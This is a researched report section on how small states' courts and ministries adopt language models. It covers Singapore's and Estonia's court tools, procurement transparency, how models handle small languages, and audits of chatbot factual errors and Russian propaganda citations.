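In August 2023 Singapore's courts signed an agreement with Harvey, an American legal AI company. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* reports that from December 2024 court users could scan a code on a notice to read court documents in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. From March 2025 the service covered everything the parties filed. It also reports that magistrates received a tool in September 2025 that summarises each side's case. Mothership's *Making small claims at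 S'pore State Courts* (2025) reports that the parties could use this tool from 2 December.

The judiciary's announcement describes the tool as extensively tested, but gives no test results or price. It names Harvey as the developer but does not identify the underlying language model, so a litigant cannot tell from it which company trained the model that summarised her evidence.

The magistrate, who still has the original documents and decides the case, is better placed than the parties to check the tool's summaries. The courts designed the tool to give factual summaries without "legal advice" on a case, but it also sets out the issues in dispute, which is part of a lawyer's work. A tenant may not know enough law to notice if a summary leaves out her best argument.

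In *Singapore* (2026), part of a survey of AI in justice systems by Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, Tan Ken Hwee, chief innovation officer of Singapore's judiciary, recalls a case with 850 volumes of documents. He argues that even a timeline that was 85% accurate would help a judge ask better questions, because the parties can correct its mistakes. This is reasonable for large cases, but the safeguard depends on parties who know their files and can afford to check them, and in a small claim both sides may be relying on the same summary.

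The Blavatnik School also says the small claims platform is designed to eventually predict likely outcomes. A prediction could persuade someone to drop a good claim before a magistrate sees it, so it would need much stronger evidence of accuracy than a summary does. As of March 2026, the courts did not use AI to predict outcomes or make judicial decisions.

Judges have been experimenting with AI-written drafts of judgments. In July 2025 Justice Aidan Xu, who oversees innovation in the courts, described using AI to write a first draft for a judge to revise. The courts have also tried generating drafts for opposite outcomes, so that a judge can look for weaknesses in her reasoning. This is probably safer than using one draft, because two conflicting drafts give the judge no single answer to accept. The courts have considered Pair Search, a government tool for searching judgments, legislation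 and parliamentary debates, which runs on the same models as ChatGPT. Court administrators are trying Microsoft Copilot for minutes and slides.

The law firm TSMP's *Judge, AI* describes a "traffic-light" model that governs the courts' own tools. Translation and summaries are green, and amber uses need closer human oversight. Putting all translation in green seems too relaxed, because a mistranslated message in evidence could change who wins, which is more serious than the confusion a mistranslated notice might cause a litigant.

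The courts issued a guide in 2024 for everyone else who submits documents. Lawyers, litigants and witnesses may use generative AI to prepare court documents, but they remain responsible for every word. They may not use it to create or alter evidence, and they can't rely on one AI tool to check another. They don't have to disclose their use of AI unless the court asks. In at least two civil cases, lawyers cited authorities that AI had invented, and the court made them pay costs personally. There is no comparable public record of errors by the Harvey tool, but without published error rates, this is only weak evidence that the tool works well.

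### Drafts and decisions in Estonian courts

Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026) describes how Estonia's courts use AI, mainly for support work. A speech recognition system called Salme transcribes hearings with a reported accuracy of about 92%. If that means 92% of words, the transcript of a 10,000-word hearing would contain about 800 errors, so clerks review the text. Another program, Krat, removes personal details from judgments. At first it made mistakes with names and addresses, and court staff had to check its work.

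Estonia's justice ministry wants to expand the use of AI in courts. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by ministry adviser Lauri, lists an AI assistant and prompting within digital case files. AI would also check submissions before they reach a judge, for example by looking for missing information in child support cases. It would then draft procedural documents and initial versions of judgments. The presentation does not name the models, so it is unclear how far these plans would make Estonian courts depend on a foreign supplier.

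Estonia automates one kind of decision, payment orders for monetary claims of up to €8,000. A computer system generates the orders from information that the parties supply, and they have the legal force of judgments. People still determine jurisdiction and make sure that documents reach the parties. The official description does not expressly tell parties that the initial decision is semi-automatic. The Blavatnik School attributes the orders to algorithms and mentions no language model, so counting them as rulings by a chatbot would be a mistake. *Robot judge*, by the Estonian law firm Ellex, confirms that no AI judges are in use in Estonia.

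Estonia has no binding rules of its own on AI in court, although judges must give reasons for their judgments however they write them. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight, but exempts purely administrative support. Transcription probably counts as administrative and drafting a judgment as high-risk. Summaries are harder to classify, because a summary of the evidence affects how a judge understands the facts.

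| | Main task | Model | Human check | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, December 2026 | Research, drafting and routine work for officials | Mistral, run by the state; Copilot also available | The official answers for the text | Dead ChatGPT link in an answer to parliament |
| Albania, October 2025 | Answers and documents for citizens | OpenAI, through Microsoft | None described for individual answers | None documented |
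| Monaco, November 2026 | Assistant for officials, planned for 2027 | Unnamed European partner | People to approve decisions | Not yet in use |
| Singapore's small claims tribunals, March 2026 | Translation and summaries | Harvey; underlying model unnamed | The magistrate decides | None documented for the tool |
| Estonian courts, March 2026 | Transcription, translation, anonymisation | Mostly unnamed | Staff review transcripts | Early anonymisation errors |

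### Why the public record is thin

Most of this evidence comes from press releases, guidelines and interviews. Little comes from tenders or audits, and governments can acquire a model in several ways that leave no clear trace in either. Lu and colleagues find that governments disclose purchases of language models less often than projects to build them, and think it reasonable to assume that some purchases never become public. Ministers have much more reason to publicise a national model than a software subscription.

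A ministry or court may gain access to a language model through software it already uses. Suppose a finance ministry renews its office software through a reseller under a framework contract, which fixes terms in advance so that public bodies can buy later without a new tender each time. The original notice might name the reseller, the maximum price and the length of the contract but not mention AI, because the software company added an assistant after the contract began. Similarly, the legal database LawNet in Singapore has introduced AI features. A court that already subscribed could start using a language model without holding a competition to buy one.

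Even a procurement notice that mentions AI gives little information about how officials use it. Australia, a larger country, signed a 12-month agreement with OpenAI for the "provision of AI". That description doesn't show whether officials used the model to summarise meetings or assess benefit claims, what information they gave it, or who checked the results. A detailed tender can set out the intended task and the required safeguards, but only usage records, tests or an audit could establish what the government received.

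Some arrangements may never appear as purchases. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials in Britain, also a much larger state, describe their partnerships with AI suppliers as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". Singapore's courts began working with Harvey under a memorandum of understanding. Tools that governments build in-house can also use an outside supplier's model without making the supplier obvious. The British government's Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. So the Singapore attorney general's statement that his office developed its own AI tools doesn't establish whose model they use.

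Staff who use consumer chatbots leave little record of it. Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at Estonia's justice ministry, said in July 2025 that "nobody really knows" how legal professionals use freely available AI tools. A ministry can block chatbot websites on its own network, but it can't easily stop officials from using them on their phones.

Public registers could fill some of these gaps. *Luxembourg Strengthens Digital Sovereignty, National Data Strategies* (Chronicle.lu, 2026) reports that Luxembourg's register of AI in the public sector is now online. But registers include only what public bodies choose or are allowed to enter. Belgium, with nearly 12 million people, is too large to meet the definition of a small state, but its map of AI projects shows this limit. The form in BOSA's *Add a project to the map of AI projects* asks whether a project is confidential, and confidential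 projects do not appear on the public map.

Shareef proposes requiring suppliers to disclose their training-data sources, subcontractors and the countries whose law applies, and to give notice before a model change affects who qualifies for a service. These disclosures would identify the company behind a reseller or an in-house tool, but would not show whether the tool helps. The public figures for the deployments described here cover only accounts, interactions and documents. There is no good measurement yet of how many errors reached citizens or how much the service improved.

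## How well do the models handle small languages?

In 2026 the best language models translate Icelandic and Maltese about as well as German. They do much worse in Fijian, and even in Icelandic they overlook mistakes that an educated speaker would catch. A ministry that wants to use a foreign model therefore has to find out how well it performs the particular task in the ministry's own language.

### Why small languages start behind

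A model learns a language mainly from the text it processes in pretraining, and small languages have little text online. Many developers train models on the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web. In early 2026, about 41% of the archive's pages were in English, 0.038% in Icelandic and 0.003% in Maltese. A model trained on that archive would process roughly 1,100 English pages for every Icelandic one.

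*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares these shares with how well 53 models translate between English and 29 other languages. The average score rises steadily with the logarithm of a language's share, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). The amount of web text in a language explains much of the difference in scores, but not all of it.

Fine-tuning adds to the disadvantage, because suppliers have little commercial reason to pay for example answers in a small language. According to Burkert and colleagues, every major developer gives languages like German and Korean dedicated training and testing at this stage, but not all of them do the same for Icelandic and Albanian. Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 models on Maltese in *MELABenchv1* and found that earlier exposure to the language, in pretraining and fine-tuning, mattered more than any other factor.

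Developers are also less likely to fix faults that their tests don't reveal. For small languages they often translate English tests by machine, and few of them can read the result. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in Icelandic linguistics check samples from twelve Icelandic tests. The specialists found no valid questions in their sample of 250 from HellaSwag-IS, a machine-translated test of common sense. In a reading test supposedly translated by humans, one answer should have been the country Turkey but used the Icelandic word for the bird, so a model with excellent Icelandic could be marked wrong.

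EuroEval, a public ranking of models that covered 18 European languages in October 2025, doesn't count HellaSwag-IS among its official tests. But one of its official Icelandic tests includes a question about Bolivia's capital whose passage and answer are about Kim Jong-Un. The three specialists found no severe flaws in their sample of WinoGrande-IS, which people translated and adapted for Iceland. Good tests in a small language are possible, but people who know the language have to spend time making them.

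### The token premium

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from strings that are frequent in its training text, so a common English word usually gets a single token while an Icelandic word may take three or four. The token premium measures the difference:

token premium of language L = tokens for a text in L ÷ tokens for the same text in English

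A premium of 1 means parity with English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measures the premium on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because every language version is supposed to say the same thing. In English, Article 1 begins "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." The Icelandic version is "Hver maður er borinn frjáls og jafn öðrum að virðingu og réttindum."

Both sentences have twelve words. Suppose a tokenizer uses one token for each English word and one for the full stop, making 13, but splits longer Icelandic words such as *virðingu* (dignity) and *réttindum* (rights), so that the Icelandic sentence takes 22 tokens. The premium is then 22 ÷ 13, or about 1.7.

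The figure of 22 is a realistic assumption. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) measured the premium for 124 translations of the same news articles and found a median between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer.

A premium of 1.7 affects a public body in several ways:

- **Price:** at the same price per token, the same text costs 1.7 times as much.
- **Speed:** a model writes one token after another, so at a constant pace an answer that takes ten seconds in English takes 17 in Icelandic.
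- **Usable length:** a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. A limit of 128,000 tokens leaves room for only about 75,000 tokens' worth of English content. Likewise, New Zealand's GovGPT cut official pages into chunks of 2,048 tokens, and each chunk would hold about 40% less of an Icelandic page.

For short questions the extra cost is tiny. At $2 per million tokens, a question that takes 1,000 tokens in English costs $0.0020, and $0.0034 in a language that needs 1.7 times as many tokens. The extra cost grows in long sessions, where the software often resends the whole conversation at every turn. Serval simulates this for French, an official language of Luxembourg and Monaco, which needs 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The simulation uses the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double for requests above 200,000 tokens. The French conversation reaches the higher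 price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each turn costs 2.8 times as much in French.

Languages with their own scripts can do far worse. Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and Lao are among a few languages whose premiums reach 10 to 14 on the least suitable tokenizers. At a premium of 10, a page of Dhivehi uses as many tokens as ten pages of English.

The premium varies widely between tokenizers, so a buyer can avoid part of this cost by choosing a model with a more efficient one. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 4.5 with two open-weight models, and suggests that people who run open models offline save on fees but use more tokens. Not all open models have higher premiums. In Serval's measurements, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 has a lower premium for Hindi (1.34) than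 OpenAI's tokenizer (1.61).

The premium can also mislead a buyer who compares suppliers. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), a study of Indian languages, points out that a tokenizer looks better than it is if it also handles English badly, because the premium divides by that tokenizer's own token count for English. Serval found that recent Claude models needed about 84,000 tokens for English articles that the other tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000. A ministry should therefore ask each supplier what it would cost to process one of the ministry's own documents.

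### Where translation has caught up

M-GATE has the broadest recent scores for small states' languages. Each model translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. Three other models compare the result with the original and rate how much of the meaning survived, and the researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The three models' average ratings agreed fairly well with those of three professional linguists (a correlation of 0.78).

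Every language gets the same English sentences, so the scores are comparable across languages. English can't have a score of its own, but German shows what the models achieve in a language with plenty of text. These are the results for the 50 hardest sentences:

| Language | Share of web pages | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Claude Fable 5 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, for comparison | 5.98% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
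| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Albanian | 0.053% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.37% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.013% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 0.0001% | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The best models now score nearly as high in Icelandic, Maltese and Albanian as in German. With 50 sentences, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Scores in Dzongkha have improved most, from almost zero with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 0.78. Some of that gain comes from letting the newer model reason before it answers, but GPT-5.5 still scores 0.72 without reasoning. The tests ran between March and July 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

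The choice of supplier matters much more for a small language than for a large one. Mistral Large 3 is only slightly behind the best models in German, but it is far behind in Maltese and loses nearly all the meaning in Fijian. Luxembourg's choice of Mistral for its civil servants is easier to defend because much of their work is in French and German, although M-GATE doesn't test Luxembourgish. A government in Fiji that wanted a European supplier for the same political reasons would give up much more quality.

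Finnish scores lower than Icelandic despite having ten times Icelandic's share of web pages. The test may be part of the reason. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so a correct Finnish translation can lose a person's gender, which the model then has to guess when translating back. Burkert and colleagues warn that their scores can't be used to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of a language pair.

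By contrast, the models handle Maltese far better than one would expect from its tiny share of the web. The researchers suggest this is because Maltese is an official EU language, with carefully translated texts and long-term institutional support. Much of the models' ability in Maltese may therefore come from the work of publicly paid translators.

When Micallef and Borg tested models on Maltese in 2025, many did poorly, especially on tasks that involved producing text, and smaller models fine-tuned for the task often did better. The models have improved since, but M-GATE would not necessarily detect bad writing. Its judges see only the two English versions, so clumsy Maltese can get full marks if the meaning survives translation back into English.

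Legal and administrative terms are especially prone to this problem. A model might translate "enforcement order" word for word into a Maltese phrase that no court uses, then translate it back perfectly into English. The score would be excellent, but a person who received the notice might not know what it was. M-GATE has no separate score for official terminology, so a ministry's own lawyers and translators have to check the terms, at least until the ministry has built a reliable glossary.

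### Grammar and speech

M-GATE also tests whether models can find grammatical mistakes. For each language, linguists wrote sentences that depend on rules English doesn't have and kept the 100 hardest, half of them correct. In one example from outside the scored set, the Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand" ends in *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. Three of the five models that the linguists used to find hard sentences missed the mistake.

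The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. Claude Fable 5 scores 0.69 on the Icelandic sentences, which means about 85 correct out of 100 if it makes both kinds of error equally often. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scores only 0.30, although both models score 0.92 for Icelandic translation. Both models score below zero on the Fijian sentences. The linguists chose different sentences for each language, so readers can use these scores to compare models within Icelandic or within Fijian, but not to tell which language the models know better.

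The linguists also chose these sentences because several models had misjudged them, so the results look worse than they would in everyday use. The models caught only 44% of the mistakes on average and tended to accept bad text. In a sample of ordinary mistakes, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. A ministry can reasonably use a good model to catch routine slips, but should be careful about assuming a text is correct because the model found no mistakes. A second model used to proofread the first one's output may miss the same mistakes.

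Tests by speakers of other small languages have had similar results. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) uses pairs of Irish sentences that differ in one point of grammar and asks which is right. Three native speakers averaged 90%, and every model scored lower, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those were the leading models of autumn 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. Ireland still has reason to check the models' Irish, because its public bodies publish in Irish for readers who will notice mistakes.

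Models need separate tests for speech, because M-GATE and *Irish-BLiMP* contain only written sentences, and a model that reads Icelandic well may still misunderstand an elderly caller with a regional accent. Estonia's courts transcribe hearings with Salme, but this is a specialised tool, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a general chatbot would handle spoken Estonian.

### What happened to the Greenlandic Wikipedia

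Machine translation can also spoil the text that later models learn from. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, and in a very small language it can make up a large part of everything online. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. (Greenland is an autonomous territory of Denmark and so isn't a small state in this report's sense, but its language faces the same problem.)

*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025), a repost of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Kenneth Wehr deleted almost everything on the Greenlandic Wikipedia when he started managing it about four years earlier. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written virtually all of the articles, and a growing number had apparently pasted in text from translation software. Wehr thought that perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed.

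In 2025 Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, decided to close the Greenlandic edition and move the remaining content to its Incubator, a site for trial editions. It had found no community of speakers to maintain the articles, and the machine-generated text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

Translation software can produce bad Greenlandic that a well-meaning editor publishes. If a developer then collects it as an example of the language, the next model learns from it and may repeat the errors. Ingimundarson and colleagues warn of the same process in other small languages, where developers turn to machine-made text because they have so little other text. A ministry could add to the problem by publishing unchecked translations on its website, since developers would have even more reason to trust them there.

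Nobody has measured how much the Greenlandic articles harmed any particular model, and developers can filter out text they recognise as bad. M-GATE's average translation score for its ten languages with the least text also rose, from 0.33 for the oldest models to 0.51 for the newest. But Greenlandic isn't one of those ten languages, and a language with only one active Wikipedia editor has little protection if the filters fail.

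Developers still have good sources of Greenlandic without the site. Greenland's language secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, has produced dictionaries, word lists and a spell-checker. Because speakers made them, these resources are a much better starting point than the deleted articles.

### What Iceland gave OpenAI

The strongest foreign models now write most small languages better than local models do, which weakens the case for a small state building its own model to protect its language. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) tested 26 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, on tasks such as inflecting words, summarising and answering factual questions. The leading commercial models consistently beat the open ones, although Kimi-K2, a large open-weight model from China, came close on several tasks. Training an open model further on Estonian helped considerably, but the strongest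 commercial models were ahead without this extra training.

Small local models are still useful for narrow jobs. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) compares models that label or classify text but don't write it. IceBERT, which was trained on Icelandic text, scored 73.6 out of 100 at classifying Icelandic sentences as acceptable or not, compared with 50.1 for a general multilingual model of the same kind. An agency that only needs a grammar checker might do well with a model like IceBERT, which is small enough to run on the agency's own machines.

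A state can also try to improve the foreign model. Iceland tried this with OpenAI, which announced the project when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The government worked with Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, and about 40 volunteers rated and corrected the model's Icelandic answers. OpenAI could then use their corrections in fine-tuning, where native examples are scarce and a few dozen careful people can improve the model.

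It is hard to tell how much the volunteers achieved. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.86 for Icelandic translation in M-GATE, well ahead of some large open models of 2025. But it scored 0.90 for Albanian, and Claude and Gemini now match OpenAI's best Icelandic scores. The volunteers may therefore have given Icelanders a model with good Icelandic a year or two sooner, which was valuable to them.

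In return for better Icelandic, the state gives away skilled work that the company would otherwise have to pay for. It also loses some control over the text, because a developer can delete a file but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it. This matters little for published laws, but much more for court files or pupils' essays, which contain personal information, and for novels and newspapers whose authors may not have agreed to this use.

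Iceland also uses up some of its bargaining power when it hands over text, because good Icelandic text is one of the few things it has that a large AI company can't easily get elsewhere. If it sets no conditions, the company has no obligation to keep the next model's Icelandic as good as this one's, or to warn the government if it gets worse. Iceland could reasonably ask for regular test results in Icelandic, a contact who fixes reported errors, and notice before a model changes.

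Giving the text to one company also makes the state more dependent on that company. Publishing it under an open licence would let every developer use it, including local ones who want to adapt an open model. The state would then have nothing exclusive to trade and would have to accept uses it dislikes. Open publication still seems better for most official text, because a small country gains more from several suppliers that handle its language well than from a special relationship with one.

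However, a government should keep some of its tests private. In the Estonian study, scores on questions from state examinations matched users' ratings of the models more closely than any other test did. Most states write new exams every year, so they have a ready supply of good questions. Once a company has trained a model on those questions, the model may score well only because of that training. M-GATE keeps its sentences private for this reason. Estonia could publish its old exam papers for anyone to train on and hold back a fresh set, along with some official notices and their approved translations, to test each new model before schools and ministries adopt it.

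## How do errors about a small country become official information?

An error becomes official information when a public body publishes it or sends it to someone in its own name. An official may copy a model's mistake into a draft that nobody corrects, as happened with the dead link in the Luxembourg foreign minister's answer to parliament. A chatbot on a government site may also give the wrong answer directly. Once the error is on a government page, it looks like good evidence to other people.

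### Where the errors come from

A model has no information about events after its training ends unless its software fetches a page about them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reports tests of four AI assistants by public broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May 2025, Finland's Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was, and it named Francis, who had died in April. Answers about national politics go out of date in the same way, as the tests showed in Belgium and Portugal, which are both slightly too large to be small states. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one, and Copilot gave the result of Portugal's 2024 election a month after the country had voted again.

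Mistakes like these probably last longer when they are about a small country. Thousands of pages report a new pope within a day, but a change to Iceland's parental leave rules may appear on only a handful.

An assistant may also treat missing information as evidence that something is untrue. Georgia's broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and answered that, according to GPB, he had not. A ministry's assistant could similarly tell users that an exemption doesn't exist because the ministry's portal doesn't mention it.

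When a model has learned little about a country's rules, it may give a larger country's rules instead. If a tenant in Luxembourg asks in French how much notice she must give, the model may answer with the rule in France, because far more text in French describes the law of France than the law of Luxembourg. Small states that share a language with a bigger country, such as Austria and New Zealand, are probably more vulnerable to this than Estonia, because almost any page about tenancy written in Estonian is about Estonia.

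The head of Estonia's AI Leap wants its app to give emergency callers 112 and not 911, as a precaution rather than in response to a documented failure. In Czechia, which has nearly 11 million people, Perplexity answered that the law prohibits surrogacy, when Czech law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. The model may have applied the rule from neighbouring Germany, which does ban surrogacy, but the EBU did not trace the error's origin. States United's *AI and Elections* warns of a similar danger within the United States, where a voter who gets another state's rules can miss a deadline.

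Software can also fetch the wrong page. ChatGPT cited two pages in its answer about the pope, and one was the unrelated Wikipedia article on Yle. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave detailed figures, many of which were in neither of its two sources. Norway's NRK received links to pages that had never existed. The broadcaster worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles, and a ministry would have the same problem if a chatbot invented links to its guidance.

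An AI model can cite an accurate source and still misreport what it says. ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that President Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Ukraine's economy minister.

Finally, an error may come from a page that somebody wrote for models to find. In January 2025 Russian sources claimed that a missile had killed a Danish F-16 pilot in Ukraine, and Denmark's defence minister denied it. For Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025), fact-checkers from four Nordic countries asked chatbots about the alleged attack that April. Microsoft Copilot's answer in Danish was that a Dane had died. Its only source was the Danish site of the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels into dozens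 of languages.

### How often assistants get facts wrong

The broadcasters in the EBU study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, mostly in their own languages, using 30 core questions that audiences had asked. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%).

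Five of the countries were small states: Finland, Georgia, Lithuania, Norway and Switzerland. Across all the broadcasters, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant inaccuracies from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 core answers per language, so chance alone could easily move a score of 45% by nine points in either direction. Chance can't explain the whole range, but some of the remaining difference may be because some journalists rated answers more strictly. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

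The 20% also doesn't measure how often assistants get facts about small countries wrong, because many of the core questions were about fast-moving world news, such as American tariffs or the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. Pension rules in Lithuania change more slowly, but fewer pages explain them, so assistants could do better or worse on them. The wording of the questions may also have caused problems. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published.

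Assistants have improved. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds about six months apart. The models in the EBU study are now well over a year old.

Tests from 2026 still found many errors. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Scotland isn't a state, but it has about as many people as Norway or Finland. Before its election in May 2026, researchers asked AI systems 75 questions about the ballot. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports that, on average, 44.4% of the answers were at least partly wrong, but Grok's error rate was only about 9%. A public body that chose its supplier on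 general reputation could easily have chosen one that made many more errors about the election.

Election questions are a reasonable stand-in for much of what people ask a ministry, because they are about dates, forms and eligibility, and AI assistants have had particular trouble with them. Democracy Reporting International tested chatbots before the 2024 European elections and found that they mostly stayed non-partisan on political questions but regularly made up information about procedures, including the date of the vote. ChatGPT told Irish voters to fill out a single form in person, although the forms were online and the right one depended on the voter's status. Euronews reported that in a 2023 test by AlgorithmWatch, Microsoft's Bing Chat got a third of election questions wrong in Germany and Switzerland. These models are obsolete, but a mistake about a deadline harms a voter as much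 now as it did then.

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examines which sources ten AI systems show to people who ask about public affairs in Hungary, a country of about 9.5 million. A small state could run a similar test itself, using questions about its own laws and having its lawyers mark the answers.

### Russian propaganda in Baltic and Nordic answers

Many false Russian claims are about the Baltic states, for example that they persecute Russian speakers or joined the Soviet Union voluntarily in 1940. An assistant that repeats these claims to people there misinforms them about their own country. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists asked five chatbots about such claims. The Estonian Language Institute followed with a much larger test, which Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes.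 The peer-reviewed *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, reported in The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, provide useful comparisons from larger languages.

| Audit | Languages | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic fact-checkers (Källkritikbyrån) | Danish, Finnish, Norwegian, Swedish | 12 questions to 3 chatbots | Most false claims rejected, but links to Pravda sites in all four languages |
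| Re:Baltica | Latvian, Russian | 4 questions to 5 chatbots | 4 of 5 chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sources |
| Estonian Language Institute (Ars Technica) | English, Estonian, Russian | 75 questions to 60 models, without web search | Large differences between suppliers |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | English | 13 prompts to 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda sites |
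| Institute for Strategic Dialogue (The Insider) | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | 300 prompts across 4 chatbots | Nearly one answer in five cited Russian state-controlled outlets |

The chatbots cited Russian propaganda much more often than they agreed with it. All five in the Latvian test rejected the claim that fascism is returning to the Baltic states. But Grok listed 25 different propaganda sources over the whole test, mostly in answers to questions in Russian, and ChatGPT supported one answer with a report by Russia's foreign ministry. Only Gemini cited none. An official who follows a chatbot's links while doing research could still end up with Russian material.

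Some of the material came indirectly, as when ChatGPT's answer in Latvian about the Soviet occupation cited a Wikipedia article that described the Baltic states as "openly pro-Nazi". The topics also include current events. A journalist from the newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT why Estonia was accusing the activist Aivo Peterson of treason, and Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly cited the Russian state agency TASS on such questions. Estonia's courts and prosecutors would have been better sources on the case.

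The risk of disinformation can also depend on the language of the question. The Policy Genome project found this when it put seven questions about Russian narratives to Western, Russian and Chinese models, Euronews (2026) reports. Training a model for a particular country may not solve this. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models built on the same base and found that the one adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when the question was in Russian. Estonia and Latvia have large Russian-speaking minorities, so a public body there that answers in Russian should test its assistant in Russian as well.

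The Estonian institute's test included neutral questions, questions containing a false assumption, and questions designed to provoke the model into spreading misinformation. A Claude model scored the answers from 1 to 5. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2 out of 100. The scoring may have been biased towards Claude models, although disinformation experts from the Estonian group Propastop checked it. Such bias is less likely to explain the low scores of the French company Mistral, because models from Nvidia and Alibaba also did far better.

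*New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that all four Mistral models tested scored under 40%. Luxembourg's civil servants use a Mistral chatbot. The test doesn't show how that chatbot performs on their work, most of which has nothing to do with Russia, but the government has good reason to run the test on its own version. Desmarais also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found in April 2026 that Mistral's Le Chat repeated false claims 56.6% of the time in French. Another NewsGuard study, cited by The Decoder, puts Mistral's rate at 36.67%, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the test.

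Buyers need both kinds of test, because a high score in the Estonian test doesn't guarantee that a model will answer well with web search on. The Estonian test required models to answer from memory. When Re:Baltica tested ordinary chatbots that could search the web, an earlier version of Claude cited several Russian state outlets.

Researchers disagree about why AI models cite Pravda sites. One theory is that Russia is "grooming" the models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from. The Nordic fact-checkers cite an estimate that 97 Pravda sites published about 20,000 articles in 48 hours. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that the usual cause is a lack of reputable coverage, which leaves the search tool to fetch whatever exists. In its test, nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to obscure claims, and only four used the link to support a false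 claim.

The data-void theory fits the evidence from search better, though the study was small, used only English and couldn't rule out that a model had learned some of the claims in training. This is a concern for small states, because a language with few journalists will have more gaps, which a hostile government can fill cheaply. The theory also suggests a practical remedy, which is to publish a clear official page on a false claim before somebody asks a chatbot about it. Denmark's defence minister had denied the story about the pilot in a post on X, which may have been harder for a search tool to find than a page on the ministry's website.

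Blocking the sites has been less successful. ChatGPT refused to link to the Pravda network's older addresses but linked to its newer ones. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that chatbots were still citing an outlet under EU sanctions. Developers can also filter training text, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for a model that covers the Baltic languages. The model's developers block known propaganda sites in every language and also filter Russian text by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects. Better detection tools need labelled examples, but *SWARM* (2026), a new collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, has none in Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian.

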